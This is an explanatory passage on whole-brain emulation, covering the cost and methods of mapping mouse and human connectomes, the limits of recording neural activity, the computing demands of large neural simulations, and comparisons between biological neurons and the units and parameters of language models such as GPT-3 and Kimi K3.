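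Microscope time is harder to reduce. An electron beam scans one spot at a time, so manufacturers have built microscopes with 91 beams that scan side by side. Such a machine captures 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but changing samples and other interruptions bring the average down to between 100 and 200 million.

A microscope that images 200 million voxels a second would take about 70 years to image a mouse brain at 10-nanometre resolution, and 20 such microscopes would take three or four years. One microscope would take about 190,000 years to image a human brain, so finishing in ten years would require 19,000 microscopes. Advanced microscopes of this kind cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, and only a handful of facilities in the world currently have several.

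### The price of a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's 1986 connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent maps of zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. These figures cover everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. Much of the saving came from software. In 2018, researchers tracing fly neurons by hand spent an average of 11.2 hours on each. The FlyWire team later corrected software tracings of about 140,000 neurons in 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron.

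The table shows what mapping each brain would cost at these prices per neuron, and how low the price per neuron would have to fall for a map to cost $1 billion.

| Price per neuron | Mouse (67 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 (worm) | $1.1 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $100 (zebrafish larva) | $6.7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $15 | $1 billion | $1.3 trillion |
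| 1.2 cents | $0.8 million | $1 billion |

Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require the cost per neuron to fall about 8,600-fold from the zebrafish figure. The 165-fold drop from the worm to the zebrafish took almost 40 years.

The $100 figure is also too low for many mammalian neurons, which are larger and have more complicated shapes. The fly's brain has about 360 synapses per neuron, whereas the MICrONS block has about 4,400. According to NIH, the block contains four kilometres of axon, an average of 33 millimetres for each neuron in it.

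The software is more likely to make a mistake when it traces a long axon. An axon that runs straight through 1 millimetre of tissue crosses 50,000 sections if each is 20 nanometres thick. If the software makes one mistake in every 100,000 sections, it will trace that axon correctly about 61% of the time. An axon 33 millimetres long would cross 1.65 million sections, and the software would make 16 or 17 mistakes on average. A single mistake near the cell body can detach most of the axon's synapses from the neuron in the reconstruction.

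Proofreading the nearby branches of one pyramidal cell's axon in the MICrONS data takes about 40 hours, which costs $400 when outsourced at $10 an hour. (The human neurons probably took less time because their axons soon left the thin slab.) At $400 per neuron, proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost about $27 billion. The actual cost should be lower, because more than three-quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small and simply shaped.

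*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks down the cost of mapping a mouse brain, using figures adapted from a report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Imaging would cost $300 million, aligning the images and tracing the neurons by software $800 million, and proofreading between $7 billion and $21 billion. Payne puts proofreading at more than 95% of the total, but its share calculated from these figures is 86 to 95%. Halving the cost of the microscopes would therefore hardly change the budget.

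### Software that proofreads

The most direct remedy is to let software correct its own mistakes. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a program on corrections people had already made to fly maps, and tested it on the map of the male fly. The program could have provided 90% of the value of one stage of proofreading at a fifth of the cost. In a second test, it attached 200,000 loose fragments to the right neurons, a task that would have taken a person four years. This raised the completeness of the map's connections by only 1.3 percentage points, because the fragments were small.

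A larger gain came from PATHFINDER, which Januszewski and colleagues introduced in 2025. It generates many possible ways of joining the fragments, and a second program that analyzes a wider area checks which results are shaped like real neurons. On high-quality images, it let proofreaders work through 84 times as much tissue in the same time.

If that gain applied to every pyramidal cell, the cost of proofreading one would fall from $400 to about $5. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain would cost about $340 million, roughly as much as imaging it. A human brain would still cost $430 billion. Older or damaged images may benefit less, since missing sections are a main cause of the errors people have to fix.

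Better software does not reduce the cost of imaging. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse brain, so at Payne's price for the mouse, imaging alone would cost around $800 billion. A billion-dollar human map would need much cheaper imaging as well as better software.

### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue before imaging it. Researchers soak the tissue in the ingredients of a gel, let the gel set, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly in all directions. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for an ordinary light microscope to separate them.

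Tavakoli and colleagues used this approach in LICONN, the first method to reconstruct every neuron in a piece of mammalian brain with a light microscope. They imaged about 0.001 mm³ of mouse cortex in six and a half hours with a standard microscope, and traced it about as accurately as the best electron-microscope projects.

LICONN can also show molecules that electron microscopes miss. The team distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses by attaching fluorescent labels to proteins found at each. Another label revealed gap junctions between astrocytes, which are supporting cells, and the same technique could in principle show those between neurons. Other researchers have imaged more than 20 proteins in one expanded sample. A map with this molecular detail would leave modellers with less to guess about the signs and strengths of connections.

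At LICONN's rate, one microscope would take about nine months to image a cubic millimetre and over 300 years to image a mouse brain. A faster system called ExA-SPIM imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but it could not resolve details much smaller than 250 nanometres, which is far too coarse to trace every axon. Nobody has yet combined its speed with LICONN's resolution. An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, so laboratories could afford many more of them than electron microscopes.

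### Barcodes and X-rays

E11 Bio, a non-profit, makes tracing easier with a method called PRISM, which uses expanded tissue. Viruses carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into the neurons of a living mouse, and each neuron produces a random subset of these proteins. The researchers then stain the tissue for each protein in turn. Each neuron's combination of proteins acts as a barcode, so software can join two fragments with the same barcode even when the axon between them is damaged or missing.

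With 18 proteins, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. If all were equally likely, a neuron would have a 0.4% chance of sharing its barcode with another in a group of 1,000, and a 37% chance in a block of 120,000 neurons like MICrONS. Software can use the position and shape of the fragments to separate many neurons that share a barcode, but a whole brain would still need more proteins.

E11 Bio and its collaborators have tested PRISM on about 0.01 mm³ of mouse hippocampus. Automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with a single colour, and software could match fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. Delivering the barcodes to a whole brain is harder. One of the better viruses for injecting into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells, and a neuron without a barcode is no easier to trace than before.

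X-rays pass through several millimetres of tissue, so researchers could cut a brain into far fewer pieces and lose less tissue at the cuts. In 2023 Bosch and colleagues used X-rays to resolve individual synapses, at a resolution better than 40 nanometres, in frozen samples treated to withstand the radiation. The technique depends on synchrotrons, large particle accelerators with long waiting lists, and is too slow to image large volumes at that resolution.

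The SYNAPSE collaboration has reached an imaging speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, a single X-ray beamline would image a human brain in about two and a half years. But the target resolution is 300 nanometres, so each voxel would have 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometre one. The images would show cells and long bundles of fibres but no synapses.

### What developers expect

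Payne predicted in December 2024 that PRISM would make mapping a whole brain at least 100 times cheaper and could deliver a mouse connectome within five years. The plan was to increase the imaged volume tenfold every year from 0.01 mm³. At that rate it would reach the size of a mouse brain in just under five years, so the schedule leaves no room for delay. Payne also suggests that once the equipment exists, mapping each further mouse brain might cost as little as $10 million.

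These are the developer's hopes, and its largest published test covered about one part in 45,000 of a mouse brain. Even if they all came true, mapping a human brain at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost about $27 billion. Forrest Collman, who worked on MICrONS, told The New York Times (2025) that a human map "right now feels like outside the range of what is possible". He is more hopeful about mapping a mouse brain, partly because his team has learned to cut a whole one into sections thin enough for electron microscopes.

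### The next ten cubic millimetres

Several teams planned to map 10 mm³ of mouse brain, a little over 2% of the total, to prepare for mapping the whole brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year, $150 million programme to fund this and related work. The largest of these efforts was a $33 million Harvard-led project to map 10 mm³ of the hippocampus. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024) describes the project as a test of a process that could scale up to a whole mouse brain.

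In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two of the programme's Harvard grants, along with billions of dollars of the university's other federal funding. The two grants had provided more than $4 million in the previous year, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Harvard and Princeton were already building the microscopes when the grants were cancelled. Harvard offered to replace up to 80% of researchers' lost funding until June 2026, and the collaborators looked into moving the grant to another institution. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the technical work seemed to be continuing without NIH money.

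The grant for a second project, led by the Allen Institute in Seattle, was not among those cancelled. The project aims to image up to 10 mm³ of a loop that connects the cortex with deeper regions, using two 91-beam microscopes. The New York Times reports that Congress cut the budget of the BRAIN Initiative, the parent programme that funds the work, by 40% in 2024, and that a further 20% cut followed in 2025.

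Some of the field's effort is also going to smaller projects. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for the FlyWire map, said in 2025 that mapping a whole mouse brain was "totally doable". *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, October 2026) reported that he is building a service through which researchers without their own electron microscopes can request and compare samples. Such comparisons could show how much brains differ, which also matters for emulation, but they won't produce a map of a complete mouse brain.

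### Recording activity in a living brain

Researchers can take years to image preserved tissue, or use more microscopes to finish sooner. Neither option helps much with a living brain, because its activity is fleeting and the neurons must stay healthy during recording. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider a mammalian connectome difficult but possible, and see no realistic way to record the activity of every neuron in a mammal's brain.

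The main obstacle is that brain tissue scatters light. In a mouse, microscopes can distinguish single active cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, which leaves out most of the brain. Stronger light reaches further but can damage the cells. Electrodes reach deeper and detect every spike of the neurons next to them, but even several of the best probes together record at most a few thousand neurons.

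The most neurons recorded at once in a mouse is about a million, or 1.5% of the brain, all near the surface of the cortex. The microscope measured each neuron only twice a second, far too slowly to detect single spikes. Measuring all 67 million neurons 200 times a second would take about 6,700 times as many measurements per second. The mouse's head also had to stay fixed in place. Microscopes light enough for a mouse to carry record about 1,000 neurons at a time.

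Even in small animals, nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once. Recordings have covered about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's nervous system. Adult flies are difficult to image because their air-filled breathing tubes scatter light and their cell bodies are tiny. These gaps look easier to close than the gap in mice, because light can reach most of the neurons in such small animals.

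A mouse connectome may therefore exist long before anyone can record most of a mouse's neurons. Modellers would have to infer how the unrecorded neurons behave from their wiring and molecules, using rules learned in smaller animals and in samples that have been both mapped and recorded, such as the MICrONS block. The recorded neurons would all lie near the brain's surface, so they might not be the most informative ones under Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory.

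Genetic methods that make neurons glow are not available for people, so human recordings come only from electrodes placed in patients. In one study of eight surgical patients, the best probe recorded about 100 neurons at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes.

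## Computing power, and simulations as large as a human cortex

Even with a complete connectome and good values for everything it leaves out, researchers would need a computer powerful enough to run the model. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to be the two main obstacles to large emulations. Supercomputers have since run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Simulations of that size need a lot of arithmetic, memory, and communication between processors.

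### What one neuron costs

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time, and a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes from a few hundred to over a thousand. Synapses often take more computation than the neuron itself. If a neuron has 5,000 incoming synapses and a spike arrives at each of them five times a second, the program has to process 25,000 arrivals a second. At ten operations each, that is 250,000 FLOP/s, compared with at most 40,000 for the integrate-and-fire neuron.

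The total of 290,000 is close to the lower end of Zanichelli and colleagues' range for a mouse neuron, which runs from 0.3 million FLOP/s for a point neuron to 4 million for a neuron with five compartments. They estimate that each neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, or 3 to 6 bytes for each of 5,000 synapses. That memory holds only the quantities that change during a run. A model that follows a connectome must also store which neuron each synapse contacts.

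Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons gives the totals below. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second.

| Brain | Neurons | Computing speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 140,000 | 0.04–0.56 teraFLOP/s | 2–4 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 21–280 teraFLOP/s | 1–2 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 26,000–340,000 teraFLOP/s | 1.3–2.6 petabytes |

The fly's totals are probably too high, since a fly neuron has far fewer synapses than a mouse neuron. The human totals are based on the assumption that a human neuron takes as much computing power to simulate as a mouse neuron.

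Zanichelli and colleagues' report gives a total of about 100 teraFLOP/s for the mouse, which fits the table. But the report's website gives 5,000 to 10,000 teraFLOP/s for the mouse and about 10 million teraFLOP/s for the human brain, with nearly the same memory as in the table. Those totals work out to roughly 70 to 140 million FLOP/s per neuron, at least 18 times the top of the published range, so they don't follow from the per-neuron figures.

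The most likely explanation is a difference in how often programs update synapses. Many simulators update every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived. For a neuron with 5,000 synapses, that is 50 million updates per second, or 50 to 100 million FLOP/s at one or two operations per update. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this reduces the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude, which is about the size of the discrepancy. The reduction is smaller if many neurons fire at high rates, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still need continuous updates between spikes.

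### Why adding processors can slow a simulation down

A large model has to be divided among many processors, and each spike a neuron fires must reach every processor that holds one of that neuron's targets. Suppose a neuron has 5,000 targets scattered at random over 1,000 processors. Each of its spikes must be sent to about 993 of them. With 10,000 processors, each spike must be sent to about 3,900, most of which hold only one or two targets. Real brains have many short-range connections, so putting nearby neurons on the same processor would reduce this traffic.

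In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) show that arithmetic took up little of the time in their simulation of a cortical circuit. They used a standard model of the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. On four processors whose cores each have their own fast memory, it ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this model. Updating the neurons took less time than any other stage of the simulation. On eight processors the model ran more slowly, at most 15.6 times faster than real time.

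The record run used 13 billionths of a joule to deliver one spike to one synapse. At that rate, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one spike a second, would need 1.3 megawatts, not counting the extra energy for moving spikes around a much larger machine. A data centre can easily supply 1.3 megawatts, but a living human brain uses only about 20 watts.

Hardware trends have made the traffic problem worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has grown about threefold, while the speed of moving data has grown 1.6-fold between processor and memory and 1.4-fold between processors. Over ten years, computing speed grows 243-fold at that rate, but data movement grows only about 10-fold between processor and memory and 5-fold between processors. Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan, a US supercomputer, is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth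 Simulator was in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

Memory therefore often determines how many chips a model needs. One of the largest graphics processors (GPUs) available in 2025 had 288 gigabytes of memory. By the table's figures, four to seven such GPUs could hold a model of a mouse brain, and 4,500 to 9,000 could hold a model of a human one. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), gives higher, round figures of 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. He expects the human model to run slowly because the chips would spend most of their time moving data.

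Some laboratories build chips specifically for event-driven networks. Intel's Hala Point system can hold 1.15 billion neurons, enough for 16 mouse brains, but only 128 billion synapses, which is probably fewer than a single mouse brain has.

### How the level of detail changes the answer

These totals all assume fairly simple neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time at each of their levels of detail, and the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy a fast enough computer. The earlier dates below assume that supercomputers continued to improve at their past rate, and the later ones assume the slower progress of ordinary computers.

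| Level | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | Year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: averaged populations | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4: spiking neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5: electrical detail of the membrane | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6: transmitters and metabolites | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 8: states of proteins | 100 million | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
| 10: single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

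Moving from level 4 to level 5 hardly changes the memory but multiplies the arithmetic by 10,000. The level 5 figure comes from 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 operations for each, and 10,000 time steps a second:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² FLOP/s

With 10¹¹ neurons, this allows 10,000 compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate the computation needed for neurons with ion channels, but with five compartments each, and their per-neuron figure gives a total of 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human brain. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 30,000, mostly because of the number of compartments. A few may be enough for many purposes, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that highly detailed models could need hundreds. Their estimates also leave out neuromodulators, supporting cells and long-term plasticity, so the emulation could not form lasting memories.

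The earlier date for level 4 was too optimistic, because supercomputers reached the required 10¹⁸ FLOP/s only in the 2020s. A machine of that class costs about $600 million. AI clusters are much faster, though at lower numerical precision. With 100,000 chips, xAI's Colossus had a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is 100 times the roadmap's figure for level 4, but 1/100 of its figure for level 5 and 1/100,000 of its figure for level 6.

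Simulating the body and its surroundings adds little to the computing power a human emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate around 100 teraFLOP/s for a detailed body and several hundred for a convincing environment, at most a few per cent of the lowest human total in the first table.

### Simulations with billions of neurons

The largest simulations have tested computers more than theories of the brain. The table shows their size.

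| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 80 |
| Whole human brain, Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 |
| Random network, Jülich method (largest run) | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 11,000 |
| Random network, Jülich method (projection) | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 5,000 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | almost 10 million | 26 billion | 2,600 |

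The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons and helps to control movement. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-sized cerebellum on Japan's K computer. Yamazaki's team took the layer thicknesses and cell densities from anatomical studies, then drew the connections at random, with probabilities that depended on where the neurons lay. The model reproduced a reflex that steadies the eyes, and one important cell type fired at rates within the range seen in animals. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time.

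Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai built the Digital Brain, the only one of these models with as many neurons as a whole human brain. They divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across, each with well over a million neurons on average. One kind of MRI scan provided the density of neurons in each cube, and another provided the probability of a connection between any two cubes. PET scans, which use a radioactive tracer, indicated what share of the connections stayed local. Schons reports that the MRI data came from one of the researchers. The model therefore reflects the large-scale layout of a particular person's brain, but the team chose at random which neurons in two cubes to connect.

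The Digital Brain ran on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each, a total of 224 terabytes, or less than 5 bytes per synapse. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, note that the Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses. If the wiring is random, a program can generate connections from a formula whenever it needs them instead of storing them. A real connectome has no such formula, so every connection has to be in memory. Simulating learning also requires storing each synapse's weight, because the weight depends on that synapse's history.

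The Digital Brain ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired. It was slow mainly because the GPUs had to wait for spikes from each other. The researchers tuned the model to match brain scans of people judging pictures, and its activity then correlated with the scans at 0.75 across the cortex. This is weak evidence that the model works as a brain does, because the team had fitted it to such scans, and each point in a scan averages over a vast number of neurons.

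Golosio and colleagues, many of them at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, store each synapse. Every GPU builds the incoming connections of its own neurons without exchanging data with the other GPUs. It also creates a stand-in for each neuron on another GPU that connects to one of its own. When a neuron fires, its GPU sends a short index number to the GPUs that have a stand-in for it, and they deliver the spike to their own target neurons, so one message can serve many synapses.

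They tested the method on a model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. Building the network took 56 seconds, down from 686 with the previous version, but the simulation still ran about 15 times slower than real time. They also simulated larger artificial networks of randomly connected excitatory and inhibitory neurons, on up to 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. For even larger networks, they used only four GPUs, which built their shares as though the rest of the network existed but didn't simulate any activity. This tests whether a network would fit in memory, but not how fast it would run.

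From these results, Golosio and colleagues projected in December 2025 that the supercomputer JUPITER at Jülich could hold 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, about the size of the human cortex. That is almost 90 times as many neurons as in the largest network the team ran. Futurism reported soon after the projection that the team had shown such a network could run on JUPITER and was preparing simulations there, but the paper contains only the projection. It is unclear whether a full-size run has taken place since. JUPITER is still among the world's five fastest supercomputers, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*.

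The mouse cortex simulation on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer has far fewer neurons but models each in much more detail, including its branches and the electrical signals along them. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* reports that the model covers 86 connected regions. The Allen Institute supplied the blueprint from two of its databases, one on cell types and the other on how brain regions connect. Neither database maps a mouse's cortex synapse by synapse, so the model's connections are plausible but not those of any real mouse. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model and is one of Zanichelli's co-authors, called it a technical milestone that shows much larger models are achievable.

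None of these simulations meets Zanichelli and colleagues' conditions for a minimal emulation, which include an accurate connectome. The simulations show that computers can handle networks of this size, but how fast a network runs doesn't indicate whether it is accurate.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two earlier projects aimed to model a real brain much more closely. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started Blue Brain in 2005 at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, to build detailed simulations of the mammalian brain. In 2009 he said a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The project's best-known result, published in 2015, was a model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had no connectome for this tissue. Its software placed realistically shaped neurons together and chose synapses from the points where they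 touched, so that the numbers of synapses matched measured averages.

The Human Brain Project, which Markram also helped to found, began in 2013 with European Union backing and a planned budget of about €1 billion. Its most famous aim was to simulate a human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow focus and its management, and the project then shifted towards shared data and software. It ended in 2023 without the promised simulation, and Futurism wrote that it "fell largely flat".

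That verdict is fair for the original promise, but the project left useful tools. Its successor, EBRAINS, gives researchers data and simulators, including NEST, on which the Jülich team based its GPU software. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a 2024 model, run on NEST, of one hemisphere of the human cortex. The model has 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses. It represents each cortical area with a small circuit adapted to that area's anatomy. Its predictions agreed with recordings of single neurons and with brain scans. A real hemisphere of the cortex has about 8 billion neurons, more than 2,000 times as many.

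### Is computing power the limit?

Computing power clearly isn't what limits the emulation of small brains. Simulating the fly's brain takes less than one teraFLOP/s and a few gigabytes by the estimates above, and Schons notes that gaming hardware can run a model of that size. Schons also estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has. Faster computers would not reveal which peptides a worm's neurons release or how strongly each fly synapse acts. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* likewise identifies experimental data as the main barrier, "not hardware or algorithms".

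The estimates cover only the computing power needed to run a finished model. Finding its parameters can take many runs, and Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how many. If a fit needed 10,000 passes through an hour of recorded activity, a model running in real time would take about 14 months. A laboratory could shorten this by running many copies of a fly model at once, but each copy of a human model would need thousands of GPUs. Studies of learning can also be slow, because the model must run for hours or days of simulated time. At the Digital Brain's slowest speed, one simulated day would take about four months.

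If modelling each neuron with a few compartments is enough, computing power is unlikely to limit a mouse emulation, since a small cluster could run it and the connectome would cost far more than the cluster. A human emulation at that level would need one of the world's largest clusters. Such clusters already exist, but a human connectome and most of the measurements needed to set the parameters do not. If faithful emulation requires thousands of compartments per neuron, or the chemistry inside each cell, none of the computers described here could emulate a human brain, even with perfect data.

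## Comparing biological neurons with artificial ones

The brain's size also serves as a yardstick for AI systems that nobody designed to emulate a brain. A claim that such a system is so many times smaller than a brain, or has the same computing power, could rest on any of four comparisons:

- neurons with artificial units
- synapses with parameters
- the brain's activity with a computer's operations per second
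- a person's experience with a model's training data

An artificial unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed curve φ:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights and the constant b are parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A unit like this resembles a very simple neuron with a graded output, but it has no dendrites and keeps no internal state from one calculation to the next.

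### Counting units and parameters

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers with 49,152 hidden units each, or about 4.7 million in total. It has 175 billion parameters.

The Chinese company Moonshot released a much larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and published its design. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters. All but one of the layers contain 896 small networks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model selects 16 of these experts in every layer, and it also uses two shared experts for every token. Each expert has 3,072 hidden units, so the whole model has

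92 × (896 + 2) × 3,072 ≈ 254 million

and it uses

92 × (16 + 2) × 3,072 ≈ 5.1 million

for any one token. These figures leave out the one layer without experts, which would add very little. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the main change to how it combines information from different tokens affects 24 of the 93 layers, so its counts are probably similar.

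| | Human brain | GPT-3 | Kimi K3, whole model | Kimi K3, in use for one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons or hidden units | 86 billion | 4.7 million | 254 million | 5.1 million |
| Synapses or parameters | about 100 trillion | 175 billion | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Connections per neuron or unit | 1,200 | 37,000 | 11,000 | 20,000 |
| Brain's neurons for each unit | – | 18,000 | 340 | 17,000 |
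| Brain's synapses for each parameter | – | 570 | 36 | 960 |

The human brain has 18,000 times as many neurons as GPT-3 has units, but only 570 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters. The ratios differ because GPT-3 is much more densely connected. Each hidden unit is connected to all 12,288 inputs and all 12,288 outputs of its part of the layer, which takes 24,576 weights. The weights that combine information from different tokens bring the total to about 37,000 per unit. That is 32 times the average number of synapses per human neuron, which accounts for the difference between the two ratios.

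Kimi K3's units have fewer weights, so the ratio of synapses to parameters is closer to the ratio of neurons to units. Some estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain are as high as 10¹⁵. The brain would then have about 360 synapses for each of K3's parameters, and almost the same number of neurons for each of its units.

Both counts depend on what one includes. Counting every weighted sum that GPT-3's layers calculate, instead of only the hidden units, raises its total from 4.7 million units to 10.6 million. In a brain, parts other than synapses can also vary in strength. The model of a three-cell crab circuit described earlier has seven synapses but 27 ion-channel conductances, so counting only synapses would miss most of its parameters.

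Language models also reuse their weights in a way that brains cannot. When a model reads a prompt, it can process many tokens at once, using the same weights to calculate each unit's output separately for each token. For a prompt of K3's maximum length, just over a million tokens, that comes to about 5.3 trillion outputs, or 62 for every neuron in a human brain. Depending on what one counts, K3 could be described as having 5.1 million, 254 million or 5.3 trillion "neurons".

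A neuron has only one voltage at its cell body at any moment, so a brain that needs to do the same job in many places at once needs many copies of the same circuit. The fly's visual system repeats its motion-detecting circuit across the eye. The model of that system by Lappalainen and colleagues has about 1.5 million connections but only 734 trained values, because all the copies share the same values. A real fly has to grow the synapses in every copy, so circuits like this have far more synapses than independent values. Reuse over time complicates the comparison less, because a language model that writes one token after another reuses its weights much as a brain reuses its synapses from one moment to the next.

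Comparing synapses with parameters is more informative than comparing neurons with units, because brains and artificial networks both store much of what they learn in the strengths of their connections. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much each could store, especially as K3 keeps its weights at about 4 bits each, close to the 4 to 5 bits that some researchers estimate for a synapse's size. But it is a poor guide to ability. K3 uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 and only slightly more units, yet it scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, far beyond anything GPT-3 could do.

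### How large a network it takes to imitate one neuron

These counts treat a neuron as equal to an artificial unit, but a neuron may do much more. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure the difference by training artificial networks to imitate a single neuron. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reprints the study.

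The researchers started with a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, with realistic dendrites and many ion channels. They simulated more than 200 hours of its activity while random spikes arrived at its synapses. They then trained networks to predict the cell's voltage, and whether it would fire in each millisecond, from the incoming spikes alone.

An artificial network counted as an acceptable imitation of the neuron if its spike predictions reached an AUC of 0.991. An AUC of 0.991 means that, given a random millisecond in which the neuron fired and another in which it didn't, the network assigns a higher spike probability to the first 99.1% of the time.

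One hidden unit was enough to imitate a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, but the pyramidal cell needed a network with five to eight layers. The team's main example had seven layers of 128 units (896 in total) and based each prediction on the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Although the researchers had trained it on random input, it also predicted the cell's response when they activated synapses in clusters or in synchrony.

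Most of the difficulty in imitating the cell came from NMDA receptors, one of two kinds of glutamate receptor in the model. These receptors let in much more current if the membrane around them is already excited, and they stay open for tens of milliseconds. The effect of a spike therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses, and a branch of the dendrite can respond more strongly to some patterns of input than to others. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors and adjusted the input so that the cell fired as often as before, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it. The cell also became easier to imitate when they restricted the synapses to part of its dendrites.

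Human neurons may be harder for artificial networks to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) applies the same test to models of human and rat pyramidal cells from the upper layers of the cortex. The networks' predictions were less accurate for the human cell than for the rat cell at every network depth. The paper attributes this to the human cell's larger, more complex dendrites and its NMDA receptors' steeper response.

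Beniaguev, Segev and London called the size of their 2021 network an upper bound, because a different kind of network might predict the cell's output with fewer resources. A much smaller one later did. The 2021 network had no memory, so for every prediction it had to reprocess the recent input to all of the cell's synapses. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed an artificial neuron that instead keeps a running summary of about 20 values, which fade at different rates, somewhat like the voltages and chemical concentrations in a real cell. In one version, the neuron also adds up neighbouring inputs in groups, as a dendritic branch might.

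| Imitation of the same simulated cell | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| 2021 network, without memory | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard type of network with memory | 266,000 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron | 53,000 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,000 |

The simulated cell has 1,278 inputs. The smallest model that imitates it needs about six parameters per input, while an ordinary artificial neuron has one weight per input.

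These results show how unreliable it is to convert neurons into parameters. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons were equivalent to 10 million parameters, the brain would have 8.6 × 10¹⁷, about 300,000 times as many as Kimi K3. At 8,000 parameters per neuron, it would have 6.9 × 10¹⁴, about 250 times as many. Both estimates are based on imitating the same simulated cell, and the second is lower only because it uses a better model to do so. An even better model might need fewer parameters, although imitating a living neuron could take more than imitating a simulated one.

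### Whether a complicated neuron does more useful work

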